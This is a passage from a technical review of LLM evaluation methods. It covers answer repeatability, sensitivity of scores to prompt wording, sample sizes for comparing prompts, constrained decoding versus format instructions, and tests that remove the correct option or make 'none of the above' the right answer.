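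Mixtral 8x7B appears in both studies, with very different results. In Atil and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, it was the least repeatable model when the prompt included examples, and it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 7% of the college mathematics questions. In Pinhanez and colleagues' tests, 98% of its answers were consistent even at temperature 1.0. The studies used different questions, and Pinhanez and colleagues required only nine matching answers out of ten, but the obvious explanation is that they took a letter straight away while Atil and colleagues let the model write at length. If so, an instruction to give the letter first can improve repeatability more than setting the temperature to 0, although for some questions it removes the model's chance to reason before answering.

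The figures for Mixtral need some caution. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points at two of the three temperatures, which is odd for a model that almost never changed its answer. One failed run in ten would explain both results, because the nine-out-of-ten rule allows one run to differ.

### Early measurements of rewording

Rewording a prompt usually changes scores more than rerunning it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout, such as the capitalization of "Passage:", the separator after it, or whether options were labeled with letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. They scored the permitted labels by the probability the model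 gave them, so no answer could be invalid. When they checked written answers instead, the gaps were larger, as one would expect if layout also affects the validity rate.

The prompt layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters beat the other by at least two points, another layout had a 14% chance of reversing the result by at least two points.

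Did examples narrow the spread? Going from one example to five did not remove it. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, found that the first example matters most. Their index measures how much the probability of a reply changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original one. For prompts xᵢ and xⱼ, where yⱼ is the reply to xⱼ and Lⱼ is its length in tokens, they average

|log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

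over all pairs. An index of 0 means that the choice of prompt makes no difference. When they varied the layout of MMLU prompts, the index for the base model Mistral 7B was 1.22 without examples, which corresponds to the probability of each token typically changing by a factor of about 3.4. One example reduced it to 0.20, a factor of about 1.2, and further examples did not reduce it any more. Llama 2 7B's index fell from 1.12 to 0.51. But Mistral 7B Instruct barely benefited, going from 1.46 to 1.39 with one example and 1.10 with three.

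This fits the Bayesian account, in which the first example removes most of the uncertainty about what kind of answer the prompt calls for. It also explains why Sclar and colleagues, who started from one example, found little benefit. The index covers the whole of a short reply, including its opening, so part of the improvement may be in the form of the answer rather than the choice of letter.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected around 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 tasks. They measured how closely the rankings of the same models agreed across different wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ten simple language tasks, agreement was between 0.27 and 0.54. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%.

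On 15 harder tasks, agreement between wordings was higher, at 0.63 to 0.87. Every prompt for these tasks included an example of the answer format, which Mizrahi and colleagues added because the models otherwise did too badly to compare. The example may have made the rankings steadier, but these tasks also used a different selection of models and were never run without the example. Scoring on these tasks required an exact match with the expected text, so a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

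### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

If strict scoring marks correct answers as wrong, some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the test itself. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of it does. They wrote 12 templates that varied the instruction, the request for an answer and the option labels, and scored the models in two ways. One method compared the probabilities of the options. In the other, the model wrote a reply and an LLM grader compared it with the correct answer.

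On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy over the 12 templates was 28 points with probability scoring and half a point with the grader. With probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%. Changing the template doesn't remove the model's knowledge of school science, so the low scores must come from how the answers were scored.

Model rankings also became steadier. For the same four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenBookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. On GPQA, the hardest of the three tests, the order of these models still depended a good deal on the template. The paper also reports correlations of around 0.9 on all three tests for the grader, but those include three proprietary models that probability scoring left out.

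On the mathematics test MATH, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings as steady as an LLM grader's (0.96 for both). A careful extractor may be enough without an LLM grader when correct answers have a predictable form.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to the prompts of six multiple-choice tests and scored the letter that each model wrote. In samples checked by LLMs and humans, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the information needed to answer them. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests with no examples in the prompt.

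| Model | Typos, split or missing words | Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Much of the disagreement with Hua and colleagues comes from what each study changed. Hua and colleagues used only well-formed templates, and the closest match in the table is the last column, where most drops are below one point. GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and only once per condition, so some of its losses may be ordinary run-to-run variance, especially as the table shows the worst result in each group. Typos cause trouble for every model here, but an evaluator who controls the prompt can correct them.

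Adding meaningless quotation marks and line breaks to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, but completely rewording the prompt did not lower it. The loss therefore looks more like a problem of form. The padding may have changed how the model's replies began, and the share of valid replies in each condition would show whether this explains the drop.

The studies also measure different things. *Brittlebench* splits the variance of right and wrong answers into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to changes in the prompt, while Hua and colleagues measure the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right under half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The part due to the prompt is 0.2 × 0.25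 = 0.05, or 24% of the total. But if the model gets 10 of those 20 questions right under each prompt, it scores 70% every time, and the standard deviation is zero.

In Romanou and colleagues' results, the prompt accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than 25% in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each condition was run only once, so the effect of a prompt can't be separated from random variation. In Hua and colleagues' study, people checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test. Whether the reply was correct depended on the template for 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues treat these results as evidence of stability, which is fair for the total score but not for single answers.

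In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues gave 34 models six wordings of each question, without examples, and took the most probable token as the answer. On average, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer, and most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.9 on every test.

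Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They counted any swap between two neighbours as a change, and models with similar scores swap easily. The rankings in Lunardi and colleagues' study seem more stable, but their models ranged from chance level to 87% accuracy, which makes the order much easier to preserve.

With sensible prompts and a reliable extractor, rewording moves a capable model's total score by perhaps a point, but many individual answers still change between right and wrong. Reasoning only reduced the average loss that typos and similar errors caused in Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models in *Brittlebench* date from 2025, so newer ones may be steadier.

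### How many questions and runs a comparison needs

An evaluator who tries several prompts usually keeps the one with the highest score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable that choice is. The study gave three small models 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, and scored every prompt on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions.

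The average correlation between two rankings of the prompts ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 with 50 questions and from 0.60 to 0.91 with 200. Even with 200 questions, the five selections of questions put three to five different prompts first for every model and test. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each selection put a different prompt first. A couple of hundred questions can rule out bad prompts but can't identify the best of several good ones.

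Du and colleagues write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this for only one of the three models. The GSM8K scores are also suspiciously low. The prompts they selected scored between 23% and 37%, while Llama 3.1 8B got about 86% in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Unreadable or cut-off answers may have determined some of the rankings.

A short calculation shows why 200 questions are too few. When two prompts face the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If these make up a share d of N questions, and the true difference is small, the 95% margin of error is about

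1.96 × √(d/N).

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, adding examples changed whether Llama 3.1 8B's answer was right on 14% of the problems. At that rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two prompts is 10.4 points with 50 questions, 5.2 with 200 and 2.3 with 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points requires about 2,700 questions, and comparing 20 prompts at once requires more questions still.

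Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from having few questions. Du and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their experiment varies the questions but does not measure variation between runs. In the GPT-4o example, the score on 100 mathematics questions had an estimated standard deviation of 3.3 points from run to run. Averaging five runs would reduce this to 1.5 points, but the uncertainty from having only 100 questions would still be about 3.4 points, on the same assumptions. It is better to use the budget for more questions when replies are short and rarely change, but a few runs per question are worthwhile when replies are long and often change.

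The winning prompt also needs a fresh set of questions, because luck helped it win on the first set.

### Repeatable scores that are still biased

Suppose a model would average 80% over all the reasonable wordings of a prompt, but gets 74% with the one an evaluator has chosen. If its score has a standard deviation of half a point from run to run, the expected squared error after R runs is

6² + 0.5²/R.

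Ten runs reduce the second term from 0.25 to 0.025 but leave the first at 36. The evaluator gets 74% every time and may conclude that the measurement is precise. Fixing the date in a system message has the same limitation, since it makes scores comparable from one day to the next but not typical of other dates. A fixed prompt may also be unfair to some models, since Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the layouts that suit different models.

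Lunardi and colleagues found that, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that changed their answers least tended to be less accurate. Four of their models match one another's accuracy on each of the six tests, with scores between 22% and 27%, as they would if all four answered every question with the same option number. The prompt may have caused this, because it illustrates the answer format with the words "respond with 1 only", and weak models could have copied the number.

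Stronger models can also repeat a mistake when the wording of the task is ambiguous. Cunha and Macedo gave GPT-5 several requirements, including "a professor cannot teach colleagues". In each of three runs, it had to write three cases that break this rule, and all nine were wrong because it took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. In the reference answer, the word referred to professors who teach a course together. Many of the researchers' students had made the same mistake. Defining "colleagues" in the prompt might have corrected it, but more runs would not have.

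## Comparisons of prompting with decoding that blocks invalid answers

A prompt can make an invalid answer unlikely but cannot rule it out, because the software still picks from every token in the vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks. For a short label set, it works like this:

1. The software splits each label into tokens and arranges them in a tree. Every path from the root to a stop token spells one label.
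2. At each position in the reply, it finds the tokens that continue a path and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, moves along that branch and repeats the process until it reaches a stop token.

An allowed token with probability p gets the new probability p/α, where α is the total probability of all tokens allowed at that position. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*.

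Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply to the Intuit article.

| First token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 30% | 50% |
| Business | 24% | 40% |
| World | 3% | 5% |
| Sports | 3% | 5% |
| Anything else, such as "Finance" or "The" | 40% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the software picks "Science". The remaining tokens in that label are "/" and "Technology". Suppose the model gives "/" a probability of only 10%, because "Science and technology" is its more likely output, and then gives "Technology" 90%. The tree allows no other token at either position, so both probabilities rise to 100% and the answer is "Science/Technology".

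Comparing the probabilities of whole labels selects "Business" instead. If the model always stops after a complete label, "Business" has a probability of 24% and "Science/Technology" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 2.7%.

Neither method is always better. Here, choosing token by token finds the reference label because the blocked text meant the same thing. But for a football story, a model might start with "World" because it is about to write "World Cup", and blocking would turn that into the topic World. This problem rarely arises if every label is a single token, like the letters A to D. With a short label set, the software can also score every whole label. *The Format Tax* explains that this is impractical when the rules allow countless replies.

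### How much blocking can change a score

Constrained and unconstrained runs of the same prompt are identical until the model picks a token outside the tree of valid answers. Blocking can therefore raise or lower accuracy by at most the share of replies that would have broken the constraint. If 99% of replies already satisfy it, accuracy can change by at most one percentage point. With random sampling, this limit applies to the average over many runs.

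Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, with the same prompt and reasoning, blocking invalid answers can't make the correct answer less likely, provided the constraint allows that answer. Blocking divides the probability of each allowed answer by one or more values of α, none of which is above 1. This also applies to wrong answers that the constraint allows, so they can become more likely too.

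The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. This matters for JSON because models often put it inside a code fence (lines of backticks before and after a block of code). If an evaluator's extractor accepts fenced JSON but the constraint forbids the fence, blocking can change replies that would have scored as correct.

### The dispute that began in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument over whether constraints harm accuracy. It compared asking for JSON in the prompt with using JSON mode, which blocks tokens that would make the JSON invalid. The requested JSON had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows accuracy on four classification tests, first with the prompt alone and then with JSON mode.

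| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 49 diseases | 55.5% → 51.9% | 60.3% → 84.9% | 23.4% → 22.6% |
| Financial topic, 5 labels | 64.0% → 66.0% | 65.2% → 66.8% | 57.7% → 54.8% |
| Plausible sports sentence, 2 labels | 80.0% → 76.8% | 78.9% → 77.8% | 73.4% → 72.1% |
| Type of stereotype | 70.6% → 78.1% | 70.3% → 67.2% | 39.5% → 74.6% |

Two scores rose by 25 and 35 points, and the other ten changed by less than 8 points. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers. But they describe the setting as guaranteeing only valid JSON. A JSON field can hold any disease name, so JSON mode can't have restricted the models to the 49 diagnoses.

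Scores on reasoning tasks were much lower in JSON mode. One task was to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in free text, 25.2% when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode. All of its JSON mode replies gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable replies were not the main cause of the losses. This is true of GPT-3.5, but not of Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K. Haiku's score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% when prompted for JSON, and 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable.

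They also tried a newer OpenAI setting that enforces a full schema, which describes the fields and what each may contain. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 83.1%. The same year, dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, published a reply. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the company blamed the reported losses on unfair comparisons.

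### Newer results for short label sets

Most later studies use mathematics problems or long records. The most direct test of a short label set is a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on film reviews. The prompt asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". They compared unconstrained decoding with decoding limited to those two words and decoding limited to other words, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing".

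| What the software allowed | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Only the two labels | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Only other words | 76.0% | 83.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Blocking invalid answers during decoding changed only one score, by 0.2 points, probably because a clear instruction had already made nearly every answer valid.

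*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested weaker models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. One task gave the truth values of A and B, defined C as "A and not B" and D as "C or B", and asked whether D was true. When the prompt asked for JSON, 33.3% of replies matched the schema, and 27.2% both matched it and were right. When decoding blocked invalid answers, every reply matched the schema and 33.3% were right.

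Both results are poor. If the values were random, always answering "true" would score about 75%, since D is false only when A and B are both false. Blocking invalid answers recovered some correct answers that had been lost to bad JSON, but most of the newly valid answers were wrong.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON records, giving the schema only in the prompt. Three fields required a value from a short list, such as "person", "place", "organization", "concept" or "other". Of 3,997 attempts, including retries, 1,126 failed.

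| Main reason for failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list of the wrong length | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Other text before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside an allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Otherwise unreadable | 1 | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, none of them caused by a value outside a list. Such values caused 8 of the other eight models' 248 failures (3.2%). Each failure is counted under only one heading, but when Verma removed the code fences, the main errors that remained were wrong lengths, wrong identifiers and one missing field.

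When the prompt listed the options, these models very rarely gave a value outside the list, although in one field they could always choose "other". Verma did not check whether the values were correct.

The prompt already told the models not to use code fences, yet all 475 of Haiku's first attempts began with one. The share of attempts with a fence fell from 49% to 34% after a sterner instruction, and to 25% with a prompt that included one correct and one incorrect example, though these comparisons used different sets of questions. The failure rate fell less, from 65% to 52% and 50% respectively, because many replies without a fence still broke a length limit. For a single label, one line of code in the extractor could remove the fence.

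### No room to reason

Researchers still disagree about why constraints sometimes lower accuracy, in large part because they treat different problems as one. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to blocking invalid answers during decoding, while *The Format Tax* attributes it mostly to the prompt. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

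A constraint can leave the model no room to reason. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a reply that could contain only an answer field. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write an unconstrained draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

The paper also tests six models on the MATH-500 competition problems. The last column shows the results of its remedy, in which the model writes a draft and the software then constrains only the final answer.

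| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt describes JSON | Same prompt with blocking | Draft, then blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

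Reddy and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from renormalising when α is small. But the unconstrained models could ignore the requested format and work through the problem before answering, and the third column counts correct answers in any form.

Another table in the same paper gives scores that count only answers that are both right and in the required form. On this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scores 40.4% with a prompt that requests the format and 43.6% with blocking. Across all six models, blocking changes the score by −0.4 to +3.4 points. If the two tables used the same prompt, most of the apparent loss consists of right answers that a strict extractor would have rejected anyway.

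### A format the prompt does not describe

Blocking also works badly when the prompt doesn't prepare the model for the required format. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked for GSM8K answers in JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. They counted a reply as correct only if the answer was right and the JSON was valid. The prompts in both blocking conditions contained no format instruction. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each model's failures and rewrite that model's system message over several rounds.

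| Model | Short JSON instruction | Blocking alone | Blocking and a task prompt | Rewritten system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

Gemma scored zero with the short instruction because it put every reply in a code fence, although 88.4% of its answers were right. GPT-4o also scored zero for this reason, and a rewritten message that banned fences raised its score to 95.2%. When blocking invalid answers during decoding was the only control, just over half of Gemma's replies were exact duplicates.

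The study by Galeone and colleagues makes a good case for examining failures and revising the prompt. It doesn't show that prompting works better than blocking invalid answers, because they never combined blocking with the rewritten message. *The Format Tax* left out constraints without format guidance, on the grounds that they produce incoherent output.

The same problem occurred with short labels in the film-review test. When the prompt specified "Positive" or "Negative" but the software allowed only other words with similar meanings, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. An evaluator could cause this by accident, for example by listing "Science/Technology" in the prompt and allowing only "Sci/Tech" in the software.

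### Distorted probabilities

A comparison can isolate the effect of blocking only if the prompt stays the same and leaves room for reasoning. *The Format Tax* comes closest to this, with six open models on two multiple-choice tests and one mathematics test. The evaluators looked for the answer even in badly formatted replies. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed one with the prompt alone.

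Qwen3 32B scored 52.0% on GPQA in free text. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered its score by 7.1 points, and enforcing JSON by blocking invalid answers lowered it by 7.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average in enforced JSON than in free text. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 with enforced XML, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only requested XML. Enforced JSON did not lower its score on that test, so a constraint can fail badly for one combination of model and format.

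Ray reports a large loss of accuracy that is harder to explain. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid, both when the prompt asked for JSON and when decoding blocked invalid answers, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with blocking. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Blocking can't distort replies that already satisfy the constraint, so either the prompts differed or the decoder enforced a narrower constraint than Ray's validity check, such as a particular order of fields. The result is a good reason to inspect some constrained replies by hand, but weak evidence that blocking distorts answers.

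### Longer structured records

Blocking usually has more to fix in a record with many fields than in a topic label, because the record has many more places for a formatting error. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt. Each model produced 11 to 14 valid records without blocking and 14 with it. The accuracy of the contents mostly rose too. With one of the two blocking programs, for example, it rose from 0.77 to 0.99 for Llama 3.2 1B. Blocking corrected errors such as prices that some models had written as text instead of numbers.

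Larger models may gain little from decoding that enforces a schema, even on records. In *OMNISTRUCT*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a schema in the prompt for 15 datasets, with and without enforcement. The scores differed by at most 3.3 points on any dataset, and neither method was consistently better.

In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, few-shot examples sometimes did nearly as well as blocking invalid answers. On GSM8K, the examples raised the strict score of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 13.3% to 48.2%, compared with 49.4% for blocking without examples. But for Llama 3.1 8B, examples lowered the score from 76.8% to 70.2%, while blocking raised it to 80.9%.

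How much blocking slows generation depends on the software. Galeone and colleagues found that responses took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with blocking as with neither blocking nor a system message. In Chavan's tests, one blocking program slowed generation by at most 4%, and another slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

### Reasoning freely and constraining only the answer

If lack of room to reason causes most of the loss, the software should constrain only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by letting models write freely and blocking invalid output only once the models were ready to give the answer in JSON. The table shows four of the nine models they tested.

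| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, all constrained | Free reasoning, no blocking | Free reasoning, constrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.4% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

For all nine models, constraining only the answer did at least as well as constraining both the reasoning and the answer. It also did better than using no constraint, partly because the constraint standardised answers such as "28.00" that the marking software would have rejected.

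On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when decoding enforced only the JSON format and 71.0% when it also required exactly four letters. In one reply, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the four-letter constraint restored the missing letter. The prompt never stated the four-letter rule, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. A fixed label set, like the four-letter rule, restricts the answer itself as well as its format.

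Drafting an answer before applying the constraint doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. In Reddy and colleagues' MATH-500 results, it closed between 33% and 76% of the gap between full constraint and the plain prompt. *The Format Tax* reports that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy, including on multiple-choice tests. Ray's version doesn't test whether drafting first helps, because it reformatted the answers from the run without blocking and so had to get the same 91.5%.

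None of these experiments used a short list of overlapping topics like those in AG News. A model may need little reasoning to sort a headline, in which case there would be little to recover.

### What the prompt still has to do

When software enforces the label set, the prompt should still list the labels, spelled exactly as they are in the constraint. If the question requires reasoning, the prompt should also ask for it before the answer, and the constraint must allow it.

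Blocking invalid answers does not give a model the evaluator's definition of a label. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search and an email, but the schema accepted only one action. Qwen3 0.6B left out the email both with and without blocking. Where labels overlap, the prompt still needs definitions or well-chosen examples.

Constrained decoding also makes it more important to include an option for items that fit none of the labels. Without that option, the model cannot reply "neither" and has to pick a label that doesn't fit, and the evaluator sees an ordinary valid answer.

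Blocking invalid answers fixes the validity rate at 100%, so evaluators can no longer use it as a warning sign. They can still check for problems by running a sample of items without the constraint and reading the replies that fall outside the label set. If there are almost none, the constraint will hardly change the score. If there are many, the replies may show whether the models misunderstood the format, refused the task or needed a label that the list doesn't contain.

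## Tests of false answers inside the allowed set

To test whether a model that follows the format also rejects false answers, researchers remove the correct answer from the allowed labels. Every remaining label is then false, so the only good replies are to decline or to answer outside the label set. For example, an evaluator might delete "Science/Technology" from the topics allowed for the Intuit story, leaving World, Sports and Business. "Business" would then be a valid answer that differs from the reference label, while "Technology" would be an invented label but a better answer.

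### Deleting the right answer

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (Xu et al., 2024) removed the right answer from the options in three tests. MCTest asks simple questions about children's stories, BANK-77 sorts bank customers' messages into 77 topics, and EquInfer asks which of four equations fills a gap in a research paper. One prompt listed "none-of-them" as an option, and another allowed that reply in the instruction. The table shows the MCTest results.

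| Model | Accuracy with the right answer present | Declined: printed option | Declined: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 43.1% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 39.0% | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| People | 100% | 96% | 97% |

On BANK-77, no model declined more than 6.2% of the time with either prompt, although GPT-4o had sorted 69.4% of the messages correctly with the full list. Some of the topics the models chose may be defensible, because a list of 77 detailed topics can easily contain a near match for the deleted one.

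With a third prompt that did not mention declining, Claude 3 Opus still gave an acceptable reply to 60.3% of the MCTest questions, often by writing the correct answer even though it was not on the list. An answer extractor would count such a reply as an invented label or, worse, misread it as one of the wrong options, because most of the models labeled their new answer with a letter from A to C that already belonged to a wrong option. Constrained decoding would have blocked these answers and left only false ones.

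A high rate of declining does not necessarily show that a model can recognise wrong answers. On EquInfer, Llama 3 chose "none-of-them" for 38.9% of the items with no right answer, far more often than GPT-4o did. But when the option replaced a wrong equation and the right one stayed on the list, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.3%, so it seems to have favoured the option whether or not it was correct. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about photographs, found a similar pattern in newer models. "None of the above" was correct for 14.2% of one group of questions. The strongest commercial models chose it about that often, but the three weakest open models chose it far more.

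### "None of the above" as the right answer

In a common variant, the researcher replaces the right option with "None of the above", which then becomes the right answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did this to 13,346 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 84% to 58% for GPT-4o, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have avoided the new option. The researchers suggest that models learn to avoid it because it is often an option in exams but seldom the right answer.

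The change also makes the task harder, so the drop is weaker evidence than they suggest that models memorize answers instead of reasoning. Recognising one right answer is easier than rejecting three wrong ones, for people as well as models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites exam research in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was correct. In the paper's own experiment with 28 models, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The wording of the option mattered too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose "None of the above" correctly 32.3% of the time, but "Answer not found" only 13.4% of the time.

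Some substitutions also fail because another option is nearly right. In an example from Tam and colleagues, the answer is "a fetus", and removing that option makes "an embryo" a reasonable choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check 100 altered medical questions and kept only the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was correct. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, so they may have marked some sensible answers wrong.

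The number of correct answers still fell clearly on the 68 checked questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The paper's text and table disagree about three other models. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, as o3-mini did among the stronger models on MMLU.

### Examples of declining

If few-shot examples teach a model what an answer can look like, they might also teach it that declining is allowed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, using questions that each model had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. They replaced the right option with "None of the above" and added few-shot examples with that answer.

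| Model | Declined, no examples | Declined, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.2% | 6.7% |

In the altered MMLU test, every example had the same answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, as base models did when all their examples said "cat". No question had a correct option besides declining, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. No one measured how many correct answers a model given these examples would have lost on an ordinary test.

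Training a model to reject all the listed answers can make it less accurate when one of them is right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "None of the above" option, which was sometimes the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where another option was right. An evaluator who adds examples of declining should mix them with examples of ordinary answers, and test the model on both questions it should decline and questions it should answer.

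### Newer models with a mixed test

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They removed the right answer from two in five questions in QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The models had reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table shows how often some of the models declined when the right answer was missing, and how often they wrongly declined when it was present.

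| Model | Right answer missing: printed "none" option | Right answer missing: "none" in the instruction | Right answer present: printed "none" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.7% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.0% | 82.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.0% | 42.8% | 13.1% |
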